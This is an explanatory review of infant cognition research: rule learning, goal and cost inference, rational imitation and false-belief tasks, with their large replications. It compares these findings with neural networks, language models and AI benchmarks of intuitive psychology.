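Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin used a network that had learned to divide speech into syllables and words. It found the syllable boundaries more accurately in strings that broke the pattern, so they suggested that babies might tell the two kinds of string apart as a by-product of segmenting speech. Three of the other networks had some way to detect repetition built in, so their designers came close to conceding Marcus's point.

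The modellers never agreed on what would count as success. Negishi looked for larger prediction errors and Christiansen and Curtin for better segmentation, and neither measure is clearly equivalent to how long a baby looks at a light. Alhama and Zuidema concluded that the debate was still unsettled after twenty years.

### Later studies of babies

*The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2019) pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants. The average effect was 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.40), compared with 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19 in the three original experiments.

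The results varied far more than chance would explain. In a later study, Marcus and colleagues found that babies learned these patterns from speech but not from tones or animal sounds, and the meta-analysis also found an effect about 0.2 larger for speech. But babies also did well with some other materials, including pictures of dogs, and tones they had first seen people use to communicate. Rabagliati and colleagues classed all of these, along with speech, as meaningful to babies. Once they took meaningfulness into account, speech made no significant further difference.

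A p-curve analysis, which uses only significant results, found good evidence that babies learn patterns from meaningful material, but the evidence was inconclusive for material such as abstract shapes.

Another problem was that the direction of the effect varied. In most studies, babies looked longer when presented with the new pattern, but in some they looked longer when presented with the familiar one. Averaging these opposite results could understate what babies have learned, but the mixture could also mean that some laboratories were mistaking chance variation for an effect.

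*Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2023) describes an early warning of this kind. In 2006, the psychologist LouAnn Gerken reported that nine-month-olds could learn such patterns but preferred the familiar pattern. She mentioned in a footnote that a pilot study with seven-month-olds had not replicated the original result.

### Two large replications

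Geambașu and colleagues then repeated the second of the 1999 experiments as closely as they could. They obtained the original syllables and tested 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories. The babies looked for an average of 6.60 seconds when the strings broke the pattern and 6.52 seconds when they followed it. In the original experiment, the averages were 7.35 and 5.6 seconds.

The replication had some technical faults. One laboratory played the test strings in a fixed order, and another lost the last three trials for ten babies. But none of the four laboratories found a difference close to the original. Geambașu and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about three times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, which is only moderate evidence for no effect. The researchers also suggest that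 the English-sounding synthetic syllables may have been strange enough to Dutch babies to distract them from the pattern.

The third ManyBabies project tested a much wider range of babies. Michael Frank mentioned in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* that it had found no effect, before the full results appeared in September 2026. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 839 babies aged 5 to 12 months, from 30 laboratories in 16 countries, and analyses data from 650 of them. The babies' families spoke 33 main languages, so the team recorded new syllables from sounds common across languages. As in 1999, babies heard two minutes of either ABA or ABB strings, then strings of new syllables.

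The babies showed no preference between strings that kept the pattern and strings that broke it. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% longer looking for strings that broke the pattern to about 2% longer for strings that kept it. In the 1999 experiment the project was based on, the difference was about 31%. Before collecting data, Visser and colleagues estimated that even 400 babies would give them a 93% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1.

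They also report that the data were about 30 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. This figure is less informative than the confidence interval, because their analysis treated effects of every size as equally plausible beforehand, and a prior that broad tends to favour the hypothesis of no effect.

The null result did not depend on the babies' age, how many languages they heard, or how the laboratory measured looking. Thirty of the 31 samples showed no significant effect, and the exception had usable data from only 15 babies. One laboratory accidentally played the training strings for four minutes instead of two, and its babies showed no effect either. *Brief Report* describes a follow-up that tested 86 of the project's babies twice, six months apart, and again found no evidence of rule learning.

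Babies who showed no preference on average could still have learned the rule if some preferred the new pattern and others the familiar one. If which pattern they preferred depended on age or something about the laboratory, the average preference should have changed with age or varied between laboratories, but it did neither. A mixture of preferences within each laboratory is harder to rule out.

The new syllables could also explain why the team found no effect. The team gave them all the same pitch and length, whereas the originals varied in both, which might have helped babies hear the pattern. Visser and colleagues think this unlikely, since other studies with similarly controlled syllables did find an effect. They also argue that an abstract rule should work for any syllables that babies can tell apart. This is a good argument against Marcus's interpretation, because a baby who learns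 the pattern only from certain recordings lacks a general ability to use variables.

The two projects partly make up for each other's weaknesses. One used the original syllables with Dutch babies, and the other used new syllables with babies from many countries. Neither tested a group of English-learning babies on the original syllables, so the 1999 result could still hold under those conditions. Visser and colleagues conclude that babies' ability to show rule learning depends at least on the context.

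Looking times may also miss some learning. McMillan and colleagues describe further tests that measure brain activity and pupil size. Earlier brain studies suggest that newborns respond differently to ABB than to three different syllables, but do not respond differently to ABA than to three different syllables. Noticing an immediate repetition may therefore be an early ability that does not extend to other patterns.

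### Networks that generalise

In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) agree that Marcus's network could not have succeeded and give a mathematical argument for why. But they attribute the failure to how the network represented its inputs. When each item or property has its own input, the network learns nothing about an input it never uses in training.

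They instead represented each item as a list of random numbers spread across all the inputs. A new item is then a new combination of values on inputs the network has already learned to use. They trained a recurrent network on ABA sequences and tested it with new items. Given a new item, it had to produce a different one and then return to the first. The network learned to do this from correct examples alone.

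Geiger and colleagues had to modify the usual network, because a standard language model cannot produce an item outside its fixed vocabulary. But they did not build in a symbol for "same". Their result disproves the claim that a network needs such a symbol to generalise the pattern, but it does not show that a network could learn the pattern from two minutes of speech.

Large language models appear to have developed something close to variables. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined Llama3-70B, a model released by Meta. They focused on attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier in a text. Suppose a model reads "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe" and has to continue. According to their account, it does so in three steps:

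- Early heads convert each syllable into an abstract role, such as A or B, based on which syllables match.
- Heads in the middle of the network work out from the earlier strings that the next role is A.
- Later heads find the syllable that has role A in the current string, and the model answers "wo".

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found similar heads in a model trained on ABA and ABB sequences. The researchers swapped parts of the model's internal activity between texts with different rules to find which heads carried the rule. These heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA sequences and to the second in ABB sequences.

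"Wo" appears many times in a language model's training data, so this test is easier than the one Geiger and colleagues used. It may also be closer to the babies' situation. The test syllables were new to the experiment, but a seven-month-old has heard a lot of speech, probably including many of the same sounds.

These findings support part of Marcus's argument. A network that generalises well may need something that works like a variable, but engineers do not have to build it in. They still have to choose a suitable design, such as one with attention heads, which make it easy for a model to compare and copy items.

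### What the babies add to the case for symbols

The claim about simple networks could be true even if the claim about babies is false. Marcus's network failed on new syllables, and that result doesn't depend on how babies perform. Even if seven-month-olds cannot learn the pattern, older children and adults can learn abstract rules, and a theory of the human mind has to explain how.

Even if babies had passed every replication, that would have shown only that they can learn the pattern, not that they use symbols to do it. Geiger and colleagues point out that bees can also learn to match identical items. If success on such a task proved that a learner had symbols, bees would have them, and the theory could not explain why some versions of the task are so much harder than others.

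If a seven-month-old can generalise a pattern after two minutes, built-in machinery is a more plausible explanation than it would be for an adult, who may have spent years learning how to do it. The replications remove most of the support for this argument from age.

Some AI researchers have followed Marcus's conclusion and given their networks built-in operations for comparing items. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) describes two other arguments for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols: symbolic models explain much of human behaviour well, and neural networks had often failed at logical inference and at combining familiar parts in new ways. Both arguments rest on evidence from adults and machines, so the null results in babies do not affect them.

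## Do infants infer goals and costs from actions?

A machine that learns what people want by watching them has to infer their goals from their actions. Babies seem to start doing this in their first year. They expect a person to keep going for the same object and to take a direct route to it, and many laboratories have found these effects. There is more doubt about a better-known claim that babies copy an odd action only if the adult seems to have chosen it freely.

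### Objects, not places

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed babies a person who repeatedly reached for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The toys then swapped places. As *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) describes, six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached to the old place for the other toy than when she reached to the new place for the same toy. Babies who followed only the arm's movement should have looked longer at the reach to the new place. Nine-month-olds did not show the pattern when an inanimate object, rather than a hand, touched the toy.

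Many laboratories have repeated the finding. In a later review, Woodward argues that it can't be explained only by the hand drawing attention to the toy, because babies respond differently depending on whether the thing that moves seems animate. But the design doesn't show what goal babies attribute to the person. As Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out, someone who always takes the bear may want the bear or may be avoiding the ball, and researchers had usually assumed that babies think the person wants the bear.

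The ability also has limits that suggest experience plays a part. Three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up, look equally at both outcomes. Liu (2021) suggests that, without practice using "sticky mittens" that let them pick up toys, they are unsure whether reaching makes anything happen. Two-step actions are harder still. If someone opens a box with a toy inside, older infants and toddlers infer that she wants the toy, but younger infants do not, according to *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (2023).

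### Direct routes

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) tested whether babies expect actions to be efficient. Twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The obstacle then disappeared, and the small circle either went straight across or jumped as before. Babies looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Other babies, who had watched the circle jump with nothing in its way from the start, showed no such preference, so the jump was not simply more interesting to watch.

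Later experiments found similar results with people, puppets and other shapes, live and on video. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) reports evidence from nine-month-olds, and Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke (2017) reported evidence from six-month-olds. The effects are probably modest, since Kunin and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 across experiments that were mostly about agents.

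The efficiency effect also seems to hold when infants are tested online. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* compares four experiments run both in person and over video calls. In one of them, Liu and Spelke's, babies' looking times were comparable in the two versions. Chuey, Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting Developmental Research Online vs. In-Person*, pooled 211 effect sizes from 3,282 children aged four months to six years. Online effects were only 0.05 smaller (95% confidence interval from 0.17 smaller to 0.07 larger). Because this analysis covers many kinds of experiment, it supports online testing in general rather than any one finding about goals.

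### What effort reveals

If babies expect people to avoid needless effort, they might also conclude that someone who makes an effort thinks the goal is worth it. *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 80 babies in three experiments.

In the first experiment, an animated character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. To reach the other target, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. It reached each target equally often, and every jump took the same time. The character then stood on level ground between the two targets and chose one. If babies had worked out which target it valued more, they should have looked longer when it chose the one it valued less.

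The other two experiments changed what made the action costly. One replaced the higher barriers with steeper ramps to rule out distance and speed as cues, and the next replaced the ramps with wider gaps to rule out height.

| Obstacle | Babies | Looking time when it chose the lower-value target | Looking time when it chose the higher-value target | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
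| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | 0.50 |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | 0.41 |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | 0.40 |

Each of the three experiments alone provides only moderately strong evidence. The p-values were 0.019, 0.015 and 0.018, and the last two came from one-tailed tests. But all three effects were in the same direction, Liu and colleagues preregistered the third experiment, and the pooled result was statistically significant at p < 0.001.

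It is less clear that babies weighed cost against reward. The character crossed the medium obstacle for one target and refused it for the other, so a baby who remembered only those two events could have passed. Liu and colleagues also compared several computer models of the babies' reasoning. The one with abstract costs and rewards fitted both these results and those of earlier studies, including Woodward's, while the simpler ones they tried did not. However, all three experiments came from the same team, and they tested only whether babies could infer which of two goals the character valued more, not by how much.

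### Running the calculation backwards

Liu and colleagues' model starts from an assumption familiar from economics, that an agent picks the action with the highest utility, meaning reward minus cost:

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

Here R(S) is how much the agent values the goal S, and C(A) is the cost to the agent of the action A that gets there. Someone who knows the rewards and costs can predict what the agent will do. An observer who sees only the action can use Bayes' theorem to go the other way:

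P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) × P(R, C)

After seeing the action, the observer updates the probability of each possible set of rewards and costs. The new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by how likely an agent with those rewards and costs would be to act that way.

Suppose a circle stands between a triangle and a square. Reaching the square takes 1 unit of effort. A barrier blocks the way to the triangle, and jumping it takes 3. The observer knows how much effort each path takes and thinks each shape is worth either 2 or 6 to the circle, with all four combinations equally likely. The circle usually picks the better option but sometimes makes mistakes, so the chance that it picks the triangle is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the triangle's utility minus the square's. The circle then jumps the barrier to reach the triangle.

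| Value of triangle | Value of square | Utility of triangle | Utility of square | Chance of jumping | Belief after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 88.1% | 78.5% |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The observer's belief that the circle prefers the triangle rises from 25% to about 79%. Without the barrier, if both routes had taken 1 unit of effort, the same choice would have raised it only to 49%. The observer can now also predict that the circle will choose the triangle about 88% of the time on level ground. Liu and colleagues think that babies make a rough version of this prediction.

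The example is easy because the observer knows the costs. In real life, someone who takes the stairs may value exercise or fear lifts, and an observer cannot tell which from one trip.

### The lamp and the forehead

If babies see actions as choices made under constraints, that might affect which actions they copy. In 1988, Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with his forehead. A week later, 8 of 12 babies did the same, while none of the babies who hadn't seen the demonstration did. The head touch works, unlike the useless taps that older children copy, but using a hand is easier.

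György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király (2002) repeated this experiment but varied whether the adult's hands were free or occupied. In the occupied condition, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When her hands were free, 69% of babies copied the head touch, compared with 21% when they were occupied. The researchers called this rational imitation, arguing that a woman with free hands must have some reason to use her head, whereas a woman holding a blanket has no choice. All the babies also used their hands on the lamp, so those who copied the head touch did it in addition to the easier method.

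Other laboratories got the same pattern, but researchers disagreed about the reason. Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011 that babies copy the head touch when their bodies can match the adult's. Babies put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean forward, and only the hands-free adult had done the same. In further versions by Paulus and colleagues, babies often copied the head touch when the adult's hands rested on two balls on the table, where they were occupied but in the right position. They copied it less when her hands were in the air, although nothing stopped her using them. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, objected that Paulus's evidence could be explained in other ways.

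Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the odd sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket distracts babies from her head. They first reproduced the original difference. Then they had the adult wear the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so that babies could get used to it. This time 73% of the babies copied her, even though her hands were just as occupied. Body position cannot explain this either, since her hands were still under the blanket.

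Beisert and colleagues go too far in concluding that their findings rule out rational imitation, because the warm-up changed more than the novelty of the blanket. During the warm-up, the adult kicked a ball to the baby instead of using her hands, so the babies may have taken the head touch as part of the same game. They also tried to reduce copying by distracting babies with red smiley faces, but the result was unclear, with 53% copying.

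In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely conceded a deeper problem with the original account, which two of them had helped write. Copying the head touch and not copying it both counted as rational under that account, so no result could have refuted it. They now proposed that when an adult makes eye contact and talks to babies, the babies treat the demonstration as a lesson and learn the parts of the action that the situation doesn't explain. In line with this, babies copied the head touch much more after a demonstration addressed to them than when they merely saw someone do it.

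Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, also expected to find the difference, but found none in the 63 children they tested in a laboratory, at home or at day care.

| Experiment | Hands free | Hands occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, original procedure | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
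| Beisert and colleagues, familiar blanket | Not tested | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Király and colleagues, addressed to the baby | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

With samples of this size, the last result has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, so it rules out a gap as large as the original 48 points. But Heimann and colleagues had left out the shivering and the remark about being cold, and babies may need such cues to see why the adult isn't using her hands. The difference therefore seems real when the procedure is close to the original, but easily lost when the procedure changes. It is weak evidence that babies reason about why an adult chose a method. Engineers have good practical reasons, independent of the infant research, to want a robot to ignore incidental details of a demonstration, such as a cook using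 an elbow because her hands are full.

### Two benchmarks for machines

AI researchers have turned the studies of goals and efficiency into tests. AGENT, a set of 3D animations that Tianmin Shu and colleagues released in 2021, has four kinds of scenario. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) lists them as goal preferences, efficient action, constraints hidden from the viewer, and trade-offs between cost and reward. Shu and colleagues checked the scenarios against the judgements of adults, not infants. They also proposed a model that solves the scenarios by inverse planning, the backwards calculation described above.

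The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, from the same year, uses simple shapes that move around a grid seen from above. In its version of Woodward's experiment, a shape goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and then the objects swap places. The benchmark scores models by their prediction error, as in the tests of intuitive physics, and guessing scores 50%. Models can first train on 28,000 example episodes, which show only expected endings and never the exact situations in the test.

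*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* reports scores for three neural networks. Two used behaviour cloning, a simple form of imitation learning that predicts an agent's next move, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. On the Woodward items they scored 26%, 48% and 48%. The 26% score means that the network had learned to predict that the agent would return to the same place. The other two tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object. All three scored at least 99% on one test of efficient movement, but the two with a memory for sequences predicted efficient movement even from agents that had been taking pointless detours.

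### Babies take the test

*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested 11-month-olds on the benchmark over Zoom. The first experiment gave 26 babies two of the tasks, and they looked longer at the unexpected ending in both. A preregistered second experiment used all six tasks, with 47 to 49 babies on each.

| Task | Ending that might surprise babies | Longer looking at it? |
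|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent goes to the other object after the two swap places | Yes (p = 0.049) |
| Efficient agent | The agent takes a detour it no longer needs | Yes (p = 0.008) |
| Inefficient agent | An agent that always took detours takes another | Not significantly (p = 0.119) |
| Two agents | The original agent, not a newcomer, switches objects | No (p = 0.071, in the other direction) |
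| Blocked goal | The agent switches objects although nothing blocks its usual one | No (p = 0.891) |
| Tool use | The agent fetches a key it does not need | No (p = 0.853) |

The two successes extend Woodward's and Gergely's findings to faceless shapes seen from above on a home computer. The goal result is barely significant, but it was also significant in the first experiment (p = 0.040).

The failures do not show that babies lack the other expectations. A study of 48 babies has only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.3, which is typical for this method. Stojnić and colleagues also suggest flaws in the tasks. In the two-agent task, the newcomer appeared only in the expected ending, and babies may have looked at it because it was new. In the tool task, the babies had never handled anything like the key. Still, a machine that passed all six tasks would be doing something 11-month-olds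 have not been shown to do with these videos.

Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants have principles that the networks lack. The evidence is good for goals, since babies expected the agent to pursue an object and no network did. It is weaker for their claim that babies, unlike the networks, expect even a previously inefficient agent to become efficient. The babies' result for the inefficient agent was not significant. The claim relies on that result not differing reliably from the one for the efficient agent, but with two small samples, a real difference could easily go undetected.

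The overall comparison is also odd because babies' preferences were small, so it penalises any model with strong expectations, even correct ones. Stojnić and colleagues put looking times and prediction errors on a common scale and measured the average distance between babies and each network across the six tasks. The networks' distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, while a hypothetical model that never registered surprise came closer, at 0.14.

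### Newer models

Those networks were small, and later models have done better. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) went back to explicit reasoning about agents, in the tradition of inverse planning. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold used a video transformer, a network that can relate any part of a video to any other. Its responses were closer to the infants' than the earlier networks' were, although its errors raised doubts about what it had learned. In 2025, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* still cited evidence that AI models often expect agents to head for places, whereas infants expect them to head for objects.

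General-purpose models that accept images and text have quickly become better at recognising intentions. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that such models did this well, but were bad at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position. A more practical test, in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), asks a model to infer a person's goal from what a wearable device sees and hears. The best model chose the right goal from a list 84% of the time, compared with 93% for people. When models had to suggest a goal themselves, only 55% of the suggestions were relevant. Scores from 2025 will understate what current models can do, but the gap between choosing and suggesting matters because an assistant has to think of the goal itself, whereas babies in Woodward's experiment had only two toys to tell apart.

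### Does inverse reinforcement learning need the babies?

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain behaviour, closely resembles what Liu and colleagues think babies do. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) describes both inverse reinforcement learning and inverse planning as methods that invert a model of roughly rational behaviour.

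Inverse reinforcement learning does not depend on the infant evidence. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000, 17 years before Liu and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues did most of the borrowing, taking their equations from economics and from computer models of how adults interpret actions. An algorithm that recovers a driver's preferences from recorded journeys would work just as well if ten-month-olds had looked equally long at both endings.

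The Baby Intuitions Benchmark has not compared the two either. Its tests left out standard inverse reinforcement learning because those algorithms usually need to try out actions in the environment, and the benchmark allows only watching, as does most of a baby's experience of other people.

The infant evidence matters more to people who want machines to start with an understanding of agents. TheScienceBreaker's *How babies learn what we want*, a popular account of the 2017 study, suggests that every child's mind already contains the "foundational software for human-like intelligence". The findings on goals and efficiency support that argument reasonably well, and the finding on effort is promising. Anyone who only needs to show that people infer rewards from behaviour can cite studies of adults. In Taylor-Davies and colleagues' experiment, players collected coloured gems worth different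 numbers of points. When they could not see where the gems were, 63 of 72 followed the character whose earlier choices matched their own scoring.

The weak point of inverse reinforcement learning is its assumption that people act more or less rationally. Even if babies assume this too, it may not be true of the adults a machine will observe. Someone who keeps putting off a medical appointment may care a great deal about their health, and a machine that took the delay as a preference for avoiding care would misjudge them.

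## Do infants understand false beliefs?

People act on their beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. If someone moves your keys while you are out, you will look for them where you left them. Psychologists call the ability to explain and predict behaviour from beliefs, desires and other mental states a theory of mind. Children pass spoken tests of whether they understand false beliefs at about four. In the 2000s, experiments without words seemed to show that one- and two-year-olds understand them too, but other laboratories have often failed to get the same results.

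### The spoken test

*Three-year-olds’ theories of mind in actions and words* describes a version of the false-belief task in which a child hears about Sally, who leaves a marble in her basket and goes out to play. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. Three-year-olds usually say the box, where the marble is, while older children say the basket. In the "Maxi" task, which *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* calls seminal, a boy's mother moves his chocolate to a different cupboard.

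The belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly just by saying where it was.

*Actions do not speak louder than words* describes this finding as highly robust and replicable, and adds that children start to pass many different-looking tests at about the same age. This suggests that they have grasped something general about beliefs, not just learned the right answer to one kind of story.

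A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a three-year-old might understand that Sally is mistaken and still fail. The child also has to follow the story, understand the question and resist saying where she knows the marble is. Psychologists therefore looked for tests that don't require children to answer a question.

### Two tests without words

In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) measured how long infants looked at an actor's actions. The actor put a toy watermelon in one of two boxes. Doors then closed in front of her, and the watermelon moved to the other box while she could not see. When the doors opened, she reached into one of the boxes. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the watermelon than when she reached into the one where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that children this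 young explain behaviour by what people believe.

Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman replied in the same year that babies might know only that people look for an object where they last saw it. Babies who knew only this rule would produce the same result without understanding belief.

Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007) tested whether two-year-olds would predict an action. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. A woman behind a panel watched a bear puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes, each below a window. The windows lit up, a chime sounded, and she reached through the window above the ball. After two of these practice trials, the toddlers saw a test in which a phone rang, the woman turned away, and the puppet took the ball away while her back was turned. When she turned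 back, the windows lit up, and an eye tracker recorded which one the toddler looked at first.

Because the ball was gone, toddlers had no reason to look at its real location. The test also had two versions. In both, the puppet removed the ball from the right-hand box, but in one the woman had only seen it go into the left-hand box. A toddler who looked at the ball's last hiding place would fail that version.

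Southgate and colleagues tested 36 toddlers and analysed 20. They left out any who had not looked at the correct window in the second practice trial, because those toddlers had shown no sign of predicting what the woman would do. Most of the 20 looked first at the window that matched her false belief.

### Repeating the window experiment

For *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018), Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues filmed new videos closely modelled on the originals. Their first experiment tested two- and three-year-olds, and their second, which was preregistered, tested 25-month-olds and adults. Kampis and colleagues, who included Southgate and Csibra themselves, used the original videos with toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest. Their only change was to replace the phone's ring, which toddlers in 2019 might not have recognised,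 with the sound of a bell.

| Experiment | People tested | People analysed | First look matched the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuwerk and colleagues, ages 2 and 3 | 48 | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, 25 months | 78 | 17 | 6 (35%) |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, adults | 115 | 54 | 36 (67%) |
| Kampis and colleagues, 24 to 26 months | 160 | 49 | 22 (45%) |

The adults did better than chance. None of the three groups of children differed reliably from the 50% expected from guessing.

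The more basic problem was in the practice trials, where the woman knew where the ball was, so toddlers did not have to think about false beliefs. In the study by Kampis and colleagues, only 49 of the 90 toddlers who paid attention and gave usable data (54%) looked first to the correct side in the second practice trial. In the second experiment by Schuwerk and colleagues, 51 of the 78 toddlers failed to look at the correct window. The researchers stopped early because, at that rate, they would have needed 230 toddlers to get the 50 they wanted. The experiment can't show what toddlers expect the woman to do when she has a false belief if they don't predict what she will do even when she knows where the ball is.

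The original study may have had the same problem. In its second practice trial, 20 of 31 toddlers looked at the correct window, and chance would produce 20 or more about 7 times in 100. Kampis and colleagues suggest that some of these toddlers were looking around or reacting to the lights, and that the 20 may also have looked at the correct window in the test by chance.

Differences in procedure might explain some of the failures. In the second experiment by Schuwerk and colleagues, the signal lasted two seconds instead of one, so the woman reached a second later than in the original. The delay cannot explain the results in Copenhagen and Budapest, where the researchers used the original videos, but the toddlers there were less attentive. The researchers excluded 34% of them for inattention, compared with 6% in the 2007 study, and wondered whether videos that held toddlers' interest in 2006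 still did so 14 years later.

Kampis and colleagues conclude that the 2007 effect is not reliable and that researchers should stop citing it as evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs. They also say their own result is not evidence that two-year-olds lack this understanding, because people can predict an action without looking at the place where it will happen. They cite a 2016 study by Wang and Leslie in which the ball stayed in the other box instead of leaving the scene. Even adults in that study, who surely knew where the woman would reach, did not reveal it by where they looked.

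### Looking times and helping

In *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce the looking-time experiment so that they could build on it. Their infants were about 18 months old, and the toy was a tomato. In the first version, 43 infants looked for 18.3 seconds when the actor reached for the tomato's real location and 21.0 seconds when she reached for its old location.

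Onishi and Baillargeon then advised them to hide the actor behind solid doors instead of a curtain, and to have a visible person move the tomato so it did not seem to move by itself. With these changes, 79 infants looked for 16.5 and 18.1 seconds. Neither difference was significant, and both were in the opposite direction to the original result.

These replication attempts changed the original design by showing each infant both endings instead of only one. Powell and colleagues also left out a condition in which the actor knew where the tomato was, so they cannot show that their display led infants to expect anything in particular.

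Their experiments on helping were more successful. In one, based on work by David Buttelmann and colleagues, an experimenter put a toy tiger in a box and left the room. A second experimenter secretly moved it to another box and locked both. The first experimenter came back and tugged at the box where she had left the tiger. Of the 94 infants who helped, 59 (63%) went to the box with the tiger instead of the one she was pulling, as in the original study. In another experiment, an adult came back to look for a toy that someone had moved. Both the 16 two-year-olds and the 16 three-year-olds pointed to the new place, or told the adult about it, roughly twice as often when the adult had not seen the move as when the adult had.

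### Tracking what others know

Powell and colleagues think infants may keep track of whether someone knows about a change without working out what that person wrongly believes. An infant who sees that the experimenter does not know where her tiger is can guess that she is looking for it and fetch it for her. But an infant who knows only that the actor has lost track of the tomato has no reason to expect her to reach into one box rather than the other. This would explain both the helping and the equal looking times. They also note that studies of macaques have found a similar pattern.

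Beate Priewasser and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a third box that was always empty. Suppose the experimenter wrongly believes that her toy is in the first box, but tugs at the third. An infant who understood her belief should conclude that she wants to open the third box for some reason other than finding the toy. The infants behaved as though she was still looking for the toy, so they did not seem to be using any specific belief of hers.

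In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) ran the looking-time test with 16-month-olds but switched actors partway through. The infants' looking times suggested that they attributed the first actor's beliefs to the new actor as well, although the new actor had no way of forming them. This result fits neither account well. Infants who track what each person knows should not do this, whether or not they also understand false beliefs.

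### ManyBabies 2

The second ManyBabies project tested whether toddlers distinguish someone who knows something from someone who does not. Its team included Baillargeon and researchers who had reported failed replications. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports its results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

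*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full manuscript. In the new cartoon, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. In four practice trials, the mouse hides in one box while the bear watches, and the bear follows it. In the test, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear leaves briefly but returns in time to watch the move. In the ignorance condition, it leaves before the mouse comes out of the tunnel and returns once the mouse is in the second box. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the picture freezes for four seconds.

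The practice trials worked much better than in the window experiment. In the last one, both toddlers and adults looked mostly at the exit where the bear was about to appear. The surprise came in the test. The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates of how much of the time that people spent watching the two exits went to the one nearest the mouse:

| Group | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear does not know |
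|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved as predicted. When the bear did not know where the mouse was, they even expected it to go the wrong way, although it had seen nothing to favour either side. Toddlers did the reverse of what the team had predicted, looking more towards the mouse when the bear did not know where it was than when it did. The abstract understates this result, reporting only that toddlers did not distinguish knowledge from ignorance "as predicted". The evidence for this reversal was strong for total looking time but weak for first looks, and the pattern did not depend on age.

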